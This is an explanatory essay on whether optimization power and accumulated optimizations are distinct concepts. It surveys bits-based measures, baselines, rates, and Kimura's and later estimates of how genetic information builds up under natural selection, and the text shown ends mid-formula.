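# Optimization Power and the Accumulation of Optimizations: One Concept or Two?

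## The question and the ideas it rests on

Optimization power is the capacity of a system to steer outcomes toward those that rank high by some standard. Engineers who can turn steel and rubber into a working car have it, and so does a strong chess player. Accumulation of optimizations is the build-up of lasting improvements that later improvements can start from. The car's designers, for example, began with a century of earlier engines, tires and gearboxes and changed only a small part of them.

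So two descriptions fit the same car. One is that somebody was very good at hitting a difficult target. The other is that a great many people each made something slightly better, and the results survived. It is not obvious whether these descriptions refer to different things, or whether a powerful optimizer is anything other than a long run of small improvements added up.

The answer affects how we compare sources of intricate things, such as natural selection, a single inventor and a whole civilization. Much of the discussion took place on blogs and forums from 2008 onward, among people who wanted to forecast what a self-improving artificial intelligence would do, but the question does not depend on that application.

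### The basic ideas

An optimization process is anything that reliably produces outcomes that rank high in some ordering of better and worse, whether or not it has a mind. A grower who plants seed only from the sweetest melons is running one. Natural selection is another, although nobody does the choosing. Organisms that copy themselves more effectively leave more descendants, so after enough generations the effective copiers make up most of the population.

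"Reliably" matters in that definition because almost any outcome ranks high in some ordering that one could invent afterwards. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on artificial intelligence, did much to spread this vocabulary. In the current version of *Optimization*, an entry in the reference wiki of the forum LessWrong, he contrasts a chess program with a ball rolling down a complicated mountain. To predict where the ball will stop, one has to follow it from bump to bump. Almost anyone can predict that the chess program Stockfish will win, though hardly anyone can predict its next move, and talk of optimization is useful in cases like this, where the end is easier to predict than the steps.

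A preference ordering is a ranking of outcomes from worse to better. For a chess player, a win ranks above a draw and a draw above a loss. The ranking need not reflect anyone's wishes. In the case of natural selection, an observer infers the ranking from what the process does, and finds better replicators at the top. Sometimes there is no ranking to infer. One variant of a gene may displace a second, which displaces a third, which displaces the first. Yudkowsky's essay *Optimization* (2008) concludes that a population in such a cycle is not optimizing.

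A ranking orders outcomes but does not measure how much better one is than another. Without such a measure, "small" has no meaning, which is a problem for anyone who wants to add up small improvements. The outcome space can give the word a meaning. It is the set of possible outcomes, together with a measure of how much weight each has when nothing is optimizing. For example, suppose a lock has a thousand settings and only one opens it. If nobody is trying to open the lock, each setting has a weight of one in a thousand, so whoever opens it has hit a target of that size.

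Yudkowsky's example in *Optimization* is a Toyota Corolla, which consists of about 10^29 atoms. Nearly all arrangements of those atoms are not vehicles. Most of the arrangements that do run would suit a driver less well than the Corolla. Shuffling the parts of the air conditioner, for example, nearly always produces a car without air conditioning. The Corolla is not the best possible car, but only a tiny share of arrangements are at least as good. Yudkowsky measures optimization power by how small that share is, converted into bits. The size of an improvement is then how much rarer the new outcome is than the old one. That size depends on the weights given to the arrangements, which somebody still has to choose.

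The remaining distinction is between the object level, the things being improved, and the meta level, the process that improves them. In biology, a wing is at the object level, and the cycle of mutation, reproduction and selection is at the meta level. Evolution rarely produces something that changes this cycle, but sexual reproduction did so by mixing the genes of two parents.

Which level something belongs to depends on the task. Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat Garry Kasparov, was the object its programmers worked on, but once running it was also the process that picked the moves. In the comments under *Optimization*, Yudkowsky warned against comparing Kasparov's effort over many games with the programmers' effort in building the machine once. The fair comparison in playing chess is between Kasparov and Deep Blue. Comparing a person with evolution risks a similar mismatch, because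 evolution built the person.

### Where the two notions appear together

Both notions appear in "Optimization and the Singularity", which Yudkowsky posted on June 23, 2008, on Overcoming Bias, a blog he then shared with the economist Robin Hanson. He treated intelligence and natural selection as special cases of a process that hits very small targets in a very large space of possibilities. Animal brains, he wrote, had long fallen short of evolution in two ways. They lacked generality, since none could produce anything like evolution's range of designs. A bee, for example, cannot work out how to build a beaver's dam. They also lacked "cumulative optimization power", since whatever a cat learns disappears when the cat dies. Humans acquired cumulative power once language and writing let them pass on their skills.

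That phrase makes accumulation sound like a variety of power, or perhaps a feature that some power has. But elsewhere in the same essay, Yudkowsky wrote that optimizers over Earth's history had exerted a constant pressure and yet turned out products at an accelerating rate, because each innovation opened the way to others. Hanson quoted this passage in his reply of the same day, *Eliezer's Meta-Level Determinism* (2008). If the pressure stayed constant while the output accelerated, the two can hardly be the same thing. Yudkowsky even treated them as the axes of a graph, with "optimization power in" on one and "optimized product out" on the other.

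Comparing pressure and product to speed and distance does not make them one concept, because a constant speed covers distance at a constant rate and Yudkowsky was describing acceleration. Something besides the pressure has to contribute, and he found it in the space of designs, where good designs tend to have still better ones nearby. By November of that year, in *Life's Story Continues* (2008), he had separate names for the two quantities: "optimization velocity" for the pace at a given moment and "cumulative optimization" for the total so far. He added that growth could accelerate exponentially with no change at the meta level, for instance if having more genes or more knowledge creates more openings for improving them.

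Hanson studied the same history through its results, which he called realized capability, meaning population and the use of resources. He was largely agnostic about which innovations lay behind the big changes. As Hanson read him, Yudkowsky ranked the causes of growth in three tiers. The kind of optimization process came first (natural selection, brains with culture, or a full artificial intelligence), followed by improvements to how that process works, such as sex or writing, and then by object-level innovations that lead to other innovations.

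Hanson doubted that the record fits this ranking, and farming was his main example. Writing appeared at roughly the same time as farming, but few people could write, and what they wrote did little to help farmers. He thought it more plausible that farming came from "a scale effect in the accumulation of innovations" in managing plants and animals. People had finally learned enough to live off the plants near one place instead of wandering.

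Hanson and Yudkowsky were arguing about growth rates, but their dispute presupposes some answer to whether optimization power and accumulated optimizations are one concept or two. In Hanson's account, farmers crossed a threshold in how much they knew, and this does not require that anyone had become better at finding things out. If optimization power is simply the stock of retained improvements, the contrast between knowing more and being better at discovery disappears, and crossing the threshold was itself a gain in power. If power and the stock are different things, we can ask which of them grew.

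The forum's own definition varied in much the same way. An early version of the wiki entry, preserved in LessWrong's edit history, defined an optimization process by solutions that are "higher rather than lower" in some ordering of outcomes. By December 2024, LessWrong's *Optimization* opened with processes that systematically find solutions better than the one used before. The next sentence, which began "More technically", was about hitting small and improbable targets.

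But the two sentences describe different things. Beating the previous solution requires a predecessor to improve on, while even a first attempt can hit an improbable target, because that only requires doing better than chance. Wiki wording is weak evidence of what anyone believes on reflection, but here it shows how easily a reader can confuse the two ideas. The version that Yudkowsky last edited, in May 2026, no longer mentions the previous solution.

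### Three possible answers

Hardly anyone has defended a settled view on how the notions are related. The three main possibilities lead to different ways of comparing evolution, a person and a civilization.

The two notions might be identical. Having optimization power would then just mean holding a stock of accumulated improvements, and no two systems could differ in one without differing in the other. Evolution, a person and a civilization could all be ranked on a single scale by adding up the improvements each of them holds. Evolution would rank high because it has accumulated billions of years of genetic change. A person's score would come mostly from what they inherited through genes and schooling, with a modest addition of their own. A civilization could never rank below one of its members, since it holds everything they hold as well as its libraries and machines.

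This view explains well a case that a commenter called Will raised under *Optimization*. Will expected to be able to build some sort of motor vehicle with a workshop, the internet and a junkyard, but on a desert island probably nothing better than a litter, or maybe a wooden bicycle. If power is stock, the castaway has lost most of it. The view explains less easily why two castaways who know the same things might do unequally well, unless the difference between their brains also counts as part of the stock.

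Alternatively, one notion might reduce to the other and still be a useful description. The temperature of a gas reduces to the motion of its molecules, but weather forecasters use temperature without tracking each molecule. Optimization power might reduce to accumulated improvements in a similar way. Someone can expect Magnus Carlsen to win a chess game without listing the lessons and corrections that made him strong. Yudkowsky's account of optimization as a viewpoint, in the current LessWrong entry, is at least compatible with this idea, though he does not draw the conclusion. One could still call a civilization more powerful than a person as a convenient summary, but would defer to the full record of improvements wherever the two disagreed.

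The reduction could also run in the opposite direction, with accumulation being only power that a process exerts repeatedly while something saves the results. On that view, the basic fact about evolution is its weak but persistent steering, and its enormous stock of optimizations follows from that steering, time and inheritance. Someone explaining a civilization's success would start with how well its members solve problems, and only then consider the knowledge it has stored.

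The last possibility is that the notions are distinct and can vary independently, so that a system could have a great deal of one and little of the other. A fair comparison would then need two entries for each system. One could still affect the other, just as height and weight are distinct but taller people tend to weigh more.

In *Protein Reinforcement and DNA Consequentialism* (2007), Yudkowsky observed that a squirrel's brain can learn where the nut trees are, which natural selection cannot do because no individual tree lasts the thousands of years selection would need. But the brain learns only within narrow domains, while selection is slowly turning some squirrels into gliders.

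Quintin Pope's *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?* (2023) contrasts learning with natural selection in a way that bears more directly on accumulation. Over a single generation, the animals of a species together go through many billions of steps of learning, but the products of that learning disappear when the generation dies. The steering that has lasting results is the much smaller amount done by differences in reproductive success, which shift the balance of inherited traits very slightly.

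If optimization power and accumulated optimizations are distinct, "which is the stronger optimizer?" has no single answer. Evolution steers weakly in any one generation but has accumulated a vast stock of optimizations. A person steers strongly but leaves little behind unless others take it up. A civilization has many capable people and the means to keep what they find. In Yudkowsky's dialogue *Surprised by Brains* (2008), a character called the Believer expects brains to outpace natural selection by about three orders of magnitude, with thousands of brains building on one another's efforts and designing whole complex machines within centuries. That forecast seems to need both power and accumulation, since equally quick brains that had to start afresh each generation would not achieve it.

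All three answers depend on where one draws the boundary of the system. Will also raised this point, using the example of two identical computers locked underground on the Moon, only one of which has enough energy within reach to get itself out. Should the energy count as part of the optimization process? Yudkowsky spoke of processes rather than optimizers partly because many achievements have no single author. He told Will that building a nuclear power plant takes an economy and a history of science. In *The ground of optimization* (2020), Alex Flint also draws a wide boundary, around a physically closed system that includes both what optimizes and what is optimized.

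The choice of boundary can decide the question without any further argument. If a civilization's library is inside the boundary, every useful book adds to the system's power, so power and the stock of optimizations look like one thing. If the library is outside, power is what the readers can do with whatever books they have, so the two look separate. An argument for any of the three answers is stronger if it does not depend on a boundary chosen to support it.

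A scientist who works alone and produces a series of theories, each better than the last, is a good test case. The scientist might be applying the same high ability each time, or might be accumulating theories, each built on the one before.

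## Optimization power: a score, an ability or a rate

To tell whether optimization power is the same thing as a stock of improvements, we need a definition precise enough to give a number. Yudkowsky offered one in 2008, and most later discussion starts from it. His definition assigns a score to an outcome, though "power" sounds like a property of the optimizer. Some people therefore average the score over many occasions, others divide it by time, and others use "power" to mean the effort that goes into a search.

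### The measure in bits

Yudkowsky first set out the measure in *Optimization* and explained it at more length six weeks later in *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008). Given a preference ordering and an outcome space with weights, the calculation has four steps:

1. Rank the outcomes from worst to best.
2. Add up the weight of all the outcomes at least as good as the one reached, counting that one too.
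3. Divide by the weight of the whole outcome space. This gives the chance that an unoptimized draw would do at least as well.
4. Take the reciprocal of that chance, and then its logarithm to base 2.

The result is in bits. Suppose a puzzle can end in eight ways, all with the same weight and all of different rank. Someone who reaches the best ending has hit one-eighth of the space. The reciprocal is 8, and since 2^3 = 8, the score is 3 bits. Other endings score less:

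| Ending reached | Endings at least as good | Share of the space | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best | 1 | 1/8 | 3 bits |
| Second best | 2 | 1/4 | 2 bits |
| Fourth best | 4 | 1/2 | 1 bit |
| Worst | 8 | 1 | 0 bits |

Each further bit halves the target, so 20 bits correspond to a target of about one in a million. Yudkowsky used logarithms because real achievements are very improbable by chance. Randomly shuffling the letters of a book would take far more than a trillion tries to produce a play as good as Shakespeare's. Logarithms also let the scores for independent tasks add up. Hitting a target that covers half of one space and another that covers an eighth of a second space means hitting a sixteenth of the two spaces combined, which is 1 + 3 = 4 bits.

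The score measures how surprising the outcome would be if nothing were optimizing. It depends only on the outcome's rank, so it doesn't measure how much the outcome matters. Yudkowsky imagined a single switch, in an unknown position, that decides whether the world survives. Forcing the switch into the right position scores one bit. One of his readers described an AI whose only goal is that a certain coin should not land heads on its next flip. The AI would score only about one bit even if it vaporized the coin and then built a Dyson sphere, a structure that captures the energy of a whole star, to power its checks that the coin was gone.

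The score also depends on having the right preference ordering. If the ordering is invented afterwards, any random-looking sequence of 30 coin flips can score 30 bits. To guard against this, Yudkowsky says that attributing preferences should shorten the description of what happens. Describing the invented preference takes about as long as describing the flips, so it fails this test.

Even with the right ordering, a high score is not always evidence of an optimizer. Another reader pointed out that if any optimizer in the area would achieve at least 100 bits, a 10-bit outcome suggests that none was at work, even though an outcome that good would occur by chance only once in 1,024 tries.

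### From an outcome to an ability

Yudkowsky wrote that an optimizer that "exerts" 20 bits of power "can" hit a one-in-a-million target. "Exerts" describes what the optimizer does on one occasion, while "can" describes an ability. This difference is harmless if each optimizer gets one try at one task, but it causes problems when an optimizer acts more than once.

A commenter under *Measuring Optimization Power* used a machine that solves a simplified Rubik's cube to show that running a machine twice can double its score without making it any stronger. The puzzle has eight states. Six of them tie for worst, one is better and one is best. The machine always leaves the puzzle in the best state, so it scores 3 bits. If someone scrambles the puzzle and hands it back, the machine scores another 3 bits. Two runs have 8 × 8 = 64 possible results, and only one of them is as good as solving the puzzle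 both times, so the total is log2(64) = 6 bits.

Dividing by the number of runs brings the figure back to 3, but this works less well for a less reliable machine. Suppose a second machine reaches the second-best state twice and the best state once in three runs, for a total of 2 + 2 + 3 = 7 bits, or 2⅓ per run. The machine may have been unlucky. If in the long run it reaches the best state 9,999 times out of 10,000, then 2⅓ bits understates its ability, which is very nearly 3.

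So the commenter proposed using the expected score when the optimizer is present:

optimization power = the average of log2(1 / *q*), taken over the outcomes the optimizer might produce

Here *q* is the chance of doing at least as well as that outcome without an optimizer. A machine that solves the puzzle 60 percent of the time, and otherwise leaves it in the second-best state, has a power of 0.6 × 3 + 0.4 × 2 = 2.6 bits, however often it runs. The commenter suggested renaming the original figure "optimization pressure exerted", so that it describes what happened on one occasion, while "optimization power" describes what one should expect.

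The optimization a person exerts in one life could differ greatly from their average across similar lives. The commenter imagined someone who happened to exert a trillion bits, but who would average only a million if their life were rerun many times with small changes. A biographer might want the number for the life that happened, while an employer might want the average.

Averaging requires choosing which occasions to average over, a choice the original formula could avoid. One reader imagined telling a village idiot the password to an enormous, abandoned bank account, which would let the idiot bring about many things that Einstein could not. The idiot has more optimization power than Einstein if the occasions include access to the account, but Einstein presumably has more if everyone starts without the password. Whether knowledge and possessions count toward an ability depends on which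 of them stay fixed across the occasions, so this is another form of the problem of the system's boundary.

In the comments under *Optimization*, Yudkowsky wrote that he would describe something as an optimization process only if it achieves the same goal across many occasions, conditions and starting points. If a small disturbance anywhere along the way would change the outcome, one may as well describe a chain of causes without mentioning goals.

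Flint made this requirement the whole definition. In *The ground of optimization*, an optimizing system is one that tends to move from a broad range of starting configurations toward a small set of target configurations, even if something disturbs it on the way. For example, a program that computes the square root of two by repeatedly correcting an estimate will still arrive at the same answer if someone overwrites the estimate while it is running. By contrast, if someone moves one of the balls rolling on a billiard table, the balls will probably all come to rest somewhere else.

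Flint's definition and the measure in bits can disagree. A bottle cap keeps water molecules inside the bottle, a small region compared with all the places they could be, so the cap scores very well on a simple count of outcomes. Daniel Filan had raised this case as a problem for some definitions of optimization. Flint does not count the bottle and its cap as an optimizing system, because a molecule placed outside has no tendency to return.

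Flint also treats strength as a matter of degree. A ball in a valley will roll to the bottom from many positions, but a barrier will stop it. Adding a robot that lifts the ball over barriers lets the system recover from more kinds of disturbance. This is closer to the everyday idea of an ability than a score for one outcome is, but it does not give a single number, because strength depends on both how many dimensions the system can recover along and how large a disturbance it can recover from.

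### Difficulty, power and intelligence

Even when averaged over occasions, bits may be the wrong measure of optimization power. Shane Legg, who was working on the definition of machine intelligence, objected in a comment on *Optimization* that the size of a target doesn't reliably indicate how hard it is to find. A tiny target in a gigantic space is trivial to find if the space slopes smoothly toward it, while a bigger target in a smaller space can be practically impossible to find if the space has little structure or its structure is misleading.

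Phil Goetz gave the simple example of finding the shortest possible vector. The answer is always the zero vector. Adding dimensions keeps shrinking the share of the space that is at least as good as that answer, but it doesn't make the problem any harder.

Another commenter, Andy, thought there should be a way to convert a hard space into an easy one, so that the targets in both became comparable. Legg agreed, and said one could list the points in order of desirability and take the first. But making the list requires solving the problem, so the conversion removes what one wanted to test.

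Yudkowsky replied that people confuse the work a process does with the work they would have to do themselves. A sufficiently brilliant programmer might find writing a chess program like Deep Blue as easy as computing the Fibonacci sequence, but the program would play just as well. Nobody finds it difficult to regulate their heartbeat, although part of the brainstem works at it continuously. When Legg was not satisfied, Yudkowsky distinguished a problem's difficulty, which is how much mental effort it seems to take, from the optimization power a process exerts on the world in solving it, and from intelligence, which is how efficiently the process uses its resources to do so.

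A reader named Toby tested this distinction in a comment on *Measuring Optimization Power* with two tasks, each of which is to output 10 million bits. In the first, all the bits must be the same. Only two strings qualify, all zeros and all ones, so success scores 9,999,999 bits. In the second, the output must be an audio file of a nice-sounding song. Many more strings qualify, so success scores less, though most people would say composing a song is much harder than printing zeros.

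Yudkowsky answered that the first task seems easy only because we see at once what short program would solve it. A searcher that could only submit random strings and learn whether each passed would find the first task harder. He thought human ideas of impressiveness are complicated, and that one should build them from the simpler notion of optimization instead of starting from them.

Legg and Yudkowsky defended different claims. Yudkowsky was right that a process can push the world into a tiny region even when doing so is easy. But he had introduced the measure to quantify the power of a mind, and Legg was right that very simple programs on modest hardware can get enormous scores.

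*How to measure optimisation power* (2012), a later forum thread, makes Legg's point with an example that doesn't rely on large spaces. One program solves subtraction problems. Another finds true-or-false values that make a logical formula true, a task for which nobody knows a method that is always fast. The tasks can be set up so that random guessing succeeds equally often at both. The two programs then get the same score, though the second would be a far greater achievement.

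David, another commenter under *Measuring Optimization Power*, suggested comparing optimizers only on a shared class of problems. On a single smooth hill, a program that always walks uphill does as well as one that can search a whole mountain range. Over many landscapes, the uphill program often gets stuck on a minor peak, so its average score is lower. This measure is again an expected score, but averaged over problems instead of occasions. It answers much of Legg's objection, but it requires choosing the class of problems.

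### Resources and effort

Yudkowsky defined intelligence as "efficient optimization", meaning optimization power divided by the resources used. He had heard a researcher propose measuring an AI system's intelligence by its memory, processing power and sensory bandwidth. This reminded him of the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra's complaint that people count lines of code as produced when they should count them as spent. By Yudkowsky's definition, evolution is stupid because it uses so much more time and material than human engineers do, even though they could not yet build a butterfly.

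The division also addresses an objection from a commenter called Nominull, who worried that a definition based on shaping the world would make someone who loses their limbs less intelligent. Yudkowsky replied that the person becomes less powerful, but must be very intelligent if they can still get their way.

Tim Tyler objected that if you don't count trials, time or resources, the "best" algorithm is usually exhaustive search, which tries every possibility. Random guessing needs about a million tries, on average, to hit a 20-bit target. If a better method needs 100, both score 20 bits, but the better method gets 0.2 bits per try and random guessing gets about 0.00002.

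In *How to measure optimisation power*, one participant argued that the original measure already includes such limits. If someone is going to smash an AI in a year and its exhaustive search would take longer, the AI achieves nothing and scores zero. A critic replied that exhaustive search would then get one score for ten minutes and another for ten years, so the method has no definite score. The first participant accepted this and assigned the score to the whole system, including its code, hardware and available power. That seems right, but it means we can't say how powerful a method is without specifying how long it may run.

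Some people use "power" or "pressure" to mean the effort that goes into a search. One reader of *Measuring Optimization Power* admitted to having confused power with effort for years. An observer can see a mind's power in its effects without knowing how the mind works, but effort depends on the method. It is roughly the number of rounds of search times the work each round takes. The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses "optimization power" in a related sense in his equation for the growth of intelligence, where it means the design effort that goes into improving a system. A search can take a lot of effort and still find nothing.

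### Bits per second

In physics, power is energy per unit of time. Dovetail, a group that works on the theory of agents, follows this analogy on its page *Optimization*. It uses "bits" for how far a system's state has moved up an ordering, and "optimization power" for optimization per unit of time. On this usage, Yudkowsky's formula measures something more like energy.

Richard Kennaway suggested measuring an agent by a rate, in bits per second, after MinibearRex (2012) reintroduced Yudkowsky's essay to the forum in *[SEQ RERUN] Measuring Optimization Power*. He immediately noted that this figure would be proportional to clock speed, and that speeding up a desk calculator a billionfold does not make it intelligent.

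This counts against using the rate as a measure of intelligence. It is less of a problem for power, because a faster calculator does get more done in the same time. A rate also gives a sensible answer for the puzzle machine. If the machine solves one puzzle a minute, its power is 3 bits a minute whether it runs for two minutes or all day.

But the machine's rate also depends on how much work is left. Once the machine has put the only available puzzle into its best state, it cannot score any more, so its rate falls to zero even though the machine has not changed. To describe its ability, we would need the rate it would achieve with enough work left to do.

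Older definitions of intelligence also differ in whether they include time. Yudkowsky's *Economic Definition of Intelligence?* (2008) quotes several of the 71 that Legg had compiled. Legg and Marcus Hutter defined intelligence by the ability to achieve goals in many environments and did not mention speed. Ray Kurzweil's definition counted time among the limited resources that intelligence uses well, and Douglas Lenat and Edward Feigenbaum's required finding an adequate solution "rapidly".

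### The choice of baseline

All the versions in bits must specify what would have happened without the optimizer. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023) makes this explicit by replacing a simple count of outcomes with a default distribution, which gives the chance of each outcome if nobody acts or if some default action is taken. An outcome's score is the base-2 logarithm of one over the default chance of an outcome at least as good. An action's score is the average score of the outcomes it might lead to, much as in the repair for the puzzle machine.

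In the comments, someone applied this to a robot that tidies a room. If the room would have had a 1-in-2,048 chance of being tidy without the robot, and the robot tidies it, the score is 11 bits. Garrett Baker had objected that someone who knew everything would never be surprised, so nothing would count as an optimizer for them. The reply was that the bits compare the actual room with the room as it would have been without the robot, so knowing that the robot will succeed does not reduce them. One could estimate the baseline by leaving the same messy room once with the robot and once without it.

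That works well for a room, but it is less clear what to remove when the optimizer is natural selection or a civilization. Another commenter thought that finding the right default was nearly the whole problem. A measure should reflect that getting a taco is easy in Berkeley and hard in a desert, but one has to understand what makes the task hard before assigning the default chances.

The baseline is especially important when comparing optimization power with accumulation. This year's car scores an enormous number of bits against a random arrangement of atoms, but nearly all of them come from earlier designers' work. Against last year's model, it scores only for this year's changes. The choice of baseline therefore determines whether a design team's score includes all the earlier work it inherited or almost none of it.

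*Towards Measures of Optimisation* also tries to account for how much better one outcome is than another. Reaching the second best of three outcomes seems more impressive if it is almost as good as the best than if it is barely better than the worst. One proposal for capturing this is to calculate what share of the default expected utility, with the worst outcome's utility set at zero, comes from outcomes at least as good as the one reached.

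This proposal is fragile because adding an impossible outcome can change the score. With three equally likely outcomes worth 0, 1 and 10, reaching the best one scores about 0.14 bits. Adding an impossible outcome worth minus a million raises the score for the same achievement to about 1.58 bits. The proposal also fails on the example that motivated it. With three outcomes, the second best always scores zero, because the worst contributes nothing to the total.

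Another approach, which builds on work by John Wentworth, translates utilities into probabilities. But each extra bit then equals one extra unit of expected utility, so multiplying the utility scale by ten also multiplies the bits by ten. Alex Altair had run into a similar problem when trying to define optimization power through the rate at which utility changes. One commenter suggested dropping utilities here, since a process can move up a ranking that has no numbers attached, and an agent needs the numbers only to choose between gambles.

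### Where time comes in

The score for a single occasion does not include time, so a solution is worth the same number of bits whether it took a second or a century, and whether one person found it in one step or thousands of people approached it gradually. An expected score does not include time either, although it requires a range of occasions, and Flint allows for a time limit within which a system has to approach its target. A rate includes time by definition. Effort usually involves time because trials take time, and so does intelligence in Yudkowsky's sense, because time is one of the resources it divides by.

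Accumulation happens over time, but the stock it leaves at a given moment is an amount. If optimization power is a score in bits, it is at least the same kind of quantity as the stock, and it makes sense to ask whether the scores of successive steps add up to the stock. If optimization power is a rate, it cannot be identical to the stock, just as liters per minute are not liters. An expected score is also in bits, but it concerns what a system would do on occasions that may never arise, while a stock consists of improvements already made and kept. The definitions alone do not settle whether an expected score and a stock always go together, because that depends on how actual optimizers work.

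## Accumulation: what must be kept for improvements to add up

Anyone who adds up scores for successive improvements has to decide what the total measures. "Accumulated optimizations" can mean the number of improving steps a process has taken, the improvements that still exist, or the optimization embodied in a finished product. These often differ greatly.

### Steps, stock and product

Suppose a baker makes 20 successful changes to a bread recipe and then loses the notes on half of them. The baker has taken 20 steps but kept only 10 improvements. The loaf can also be scored in bits by comparing it with loaves made from random ingredients and baking times. A single change, such as adding yeast, might account for most of that score.

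Some examples in Yudkowsky's June 2008 essay, since retitled *Optimization and the Intelligence Explosion*, involve similar gaps. Cats learn in many steps but leave no stock, because what they learn dies with them. Bees and beavers make impressive products. A dam is a very improbable arrangement of branches and mud, but no beaver worked out how to build one. The steps happened through natural selection and beavers inherited the results, so the dam's high score is poor evidence that beavers are inventive.

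An animal can also have a stock that doesn't show in its body. Worden (2022), in *A Speed Limit for Evolution: Postscript*, imagines moles that still have the genes for eyes, although another gene stops the eyes from developing. If their descendants moved back into the light, they could recover working eyes within a few generations, far faster than evolution could produce eyes from scratch.

Peck and Waxman (2025), in *How can we measure the information created by natural selection?*, score an organism by log2(Ω/*Q*), where Ω is the number of possible types of organism and *Q* is the number at least as fit as this one. This is Yudkowsky's measure with every type weighted equally. In their example, a standard model of evolution starts from a random genome of 5 million letters, with four possible letters at each position. The population adopts single-letter changes that increase fitness until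 no such change remains.

If each letter affects fitness independently, about three-quarters of the letters have to change, and the population reaches the best possible genome. If the effect of every letter depends on all the others, evolution gets stuck after only about 17 changes, at a genome that any single-letter change would make worse. Nearly all of its letters are still the random ones it started with. That genome has beaten only its 15 million nearest neighbors, so a rough estimate of its score is log2(15 million), or 24 bits.

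| | Letters act independently | Each letter's effect depends on all the others |
|---|---|---|
| Improving steps | about 3.75 million | about 17 |
| Score of the final genome | 10 million bits | roughly 24 bits |
| Estimate from counting the letters that selection protects | 10 million bits | 10 million bits |

The last row comes from a common shortcut, counting two bits for every genome letter that can't change without harm. The shortcut fails badly in the second case because every part of a product can matter even if hardly any part has ever been improved.

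The computer scientist Scott Aaronson had made a similar point in the comments under Yudkowsky's *Natural Selection's Speed Limit and Complexity Bound* (2007). He described a program whose bits are mostly random or follow mechanically from earlier bits, and a programmer who can correct only a limited number of them. Far more bits than the programmer corrected could be essential to how the finished program works.

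### Three conditions

Improvements add up only if something keeps them, later steps start from them, and the preference ordering stays the same.

Cats don't meet the first condition, retention, so a great deal of learning is lost. Pope estimates that a brain making two updates per second would make about 1.2 billion in a 20-year generation.

Improvements can accumulate even when retention is imperfect, and natural selection depends on some imperfection. Glasenapp and Gatenby (2026), in *Fisher Information Limits on Genetic Stability, Diversity, and Regulation*, treat inheritance as a noisy channel, one that introduces errors into what it transmits. Accurate copying preserves what works, but without copying errors selection would have no new variants to choose from.

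A process can also keep its results without building on them. Suppose someone makes every attempt at random and keeps only the best result so far. After *n* attempts, the best is typically in about the top 1/*n* of possible outcomes, which gives it a score of roughly log2(*n*) bits. A thousand attempts give about 10 bits and a million about 20, and each further bit requires doubling the number of attempts. Progress can be much faster if each attempt modifies the best earlier result, as in Richard Dawkins's letter-matching program, but only if good results have better ones nearby. In Peck and Waxman's second case, every step starts from the one before, and the process still runs out of improvements after 17.

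The last condition is a stable preference ordering. Suppose the climate alternates between snowy centuries, which favor white hares, and snowless centuries, which favor brown ones. Selection might work effectively in every century and still leave the hares the same color as a thousand years earlier. Improvements also fail to add up when gene variants displace one another in a cycle.

A change in the ordering can also make an improvement worthless without removing it. The moles keep their instructions for eyes after going underground, but eyes no longer help them. Such changes rarely make every improvement worthless at once. A hare with the wrong coat still has a working heart, so one can ask how much of an old stock keeps its value under the new ordering.

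### Kimura's estimate

People have measured accumulation most carefully in natural selection. The geneticist Motoo Kimura published an early estimate in *Genetic load of a population and its significance in evolution* (1960) and developed it in *Natural selection as the process of accumulating genetic information in adaptive evolution* (1961). He defined genetic information as the negative logarithm of the probability that a genetic constitution would occur by chance. With a base-2 logarithm, this has the same form as a score in bits.

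Kimura connected the growth of this information to a cost. While a better variant of a gene is spreading, some individuals still carry the worse one, so average fitness is lower than it would be if everyone had the better variant. He called this shortfall the substitutional load. Fruit of Preterition's *Selection As Noisy Channel*, a post that collects classic results in population genetics, shows why the total shortfall depends only on how rare the variant was at the start:

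1. Let *p* be the variant's current frequency and *s* its advantage. The shortfall in each generation is about *s*(1 − *p*).
2. The frequency rises by about *sp*(1 − *p*) in each generation.
3. Dividing the shortfall by the rise gives 1/*p*. The advantage *s* cancels, because a weaker advantage means a smaller shortfall that lasts for more generations.
4. Adding up 1/*p* from the starting frequency *p*₀ to 1 gives a total shortfall of −ln *p*₀.

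For a variant that starts at one in a million, the total is about 13.8. Its spread to the whole population is worth log2(1,000,000), or about 19.9 bits. The ratio is the same for any starting frequency, at 1/ln 2 or about 1.44 bits per unit of shortfall. Kimura's formula is therefore

*H* = *L*ₑ / ln 2 ≈ 1.44 *L*ₑ

where *H* is the information gained per generation and *L*ₑ is the substitutional load per generation. Kimura put the load at 0.199, which gives about 0.29 bits per generation. For the 500 million years since the beginning of the Cambrian period, he arrived at a total on the order of 10^8 bits, which fits a generation time of about a year.

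Kimura calculated the figure of 0.199 rather than measuring it. He started from the hypothesis that evolution minimizes the total load by adjusting mutation rates and how strongly a single copy of a harmful gene acts. He also assumed that one gene replaces another every 300 generations, a rate he took from the biologist J. B. S. Haldane. The hypothesis had some support, because the mutation rate and gene effects it predicted agreed fairly well with observations of fruit flies.

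But 0.29 bits per generation and one replacement every 300 generations imply about 87 bits per replacement. In the simple derivation above, a variant would have to start at a frequency of around one in 10^26 to yield that much information. The likely explanation is that Kimura's genes have little effect in single copies, so a rare variant spreads slowly and adds more to the load. If so, converting the whole load into bits overstates the information gained.

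Kimura added up the gains of 500 million years and concluded that the total, 10^8 bits, must correspond to the improved organization of today's higher animals. This assumes that all the gains were kept, which is correct only if all three conditions held throughout. But in the replacements he described, the new variants were better fitted "to a new environment", so the ordering was changing during that time. The total is therefore better evidence of how much selection has done than of how much of the result remains.

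### How fast information can build up

Worden reached a similar limit in 1995. If each pair averages *N* offspring, the information expressed in a species' bodies and behavior can grow in the long run by no more than about log2(*N*/2) bits per generation. With four offspring per pair, the limit is one bit, which is enough to make a population that is half blue-eyed and half brown-eyed entirely blue-eyed.

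In 1999 the physicist David MacKay derived a much faster rate for species that mix the genes of two parents. In his model, a genome of *G* bits could gain on the order of √*G* bits per generation, or about 10,000 for a genome of 100 million bits. Worden replied that MacKay's model adds up the contributions of separate genes, while real genes depend on one another. For example, many chemical processes in a cell need a chain of enzymes and fail if one enzyme doesn't work.

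That is a good objection to MacKay's model, but it doesn't establish the one-bit limit. Hledík, Barton and Tkačik (2022), in *Accumulation and maintenance of information in evolution*, proved a more general limit that can be far higher. They imagine evolution running many times from the same conditions, with selection and without it. If selection makes no difference, the two sets of results look alike and the information is zero. If selection always puts a particular letter at each of *n* positions that would otherwise be random, the information is 2*n* bits. In general it is

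*D* = the sum over all results of *ψ* log2(*ψ*/*φ*)

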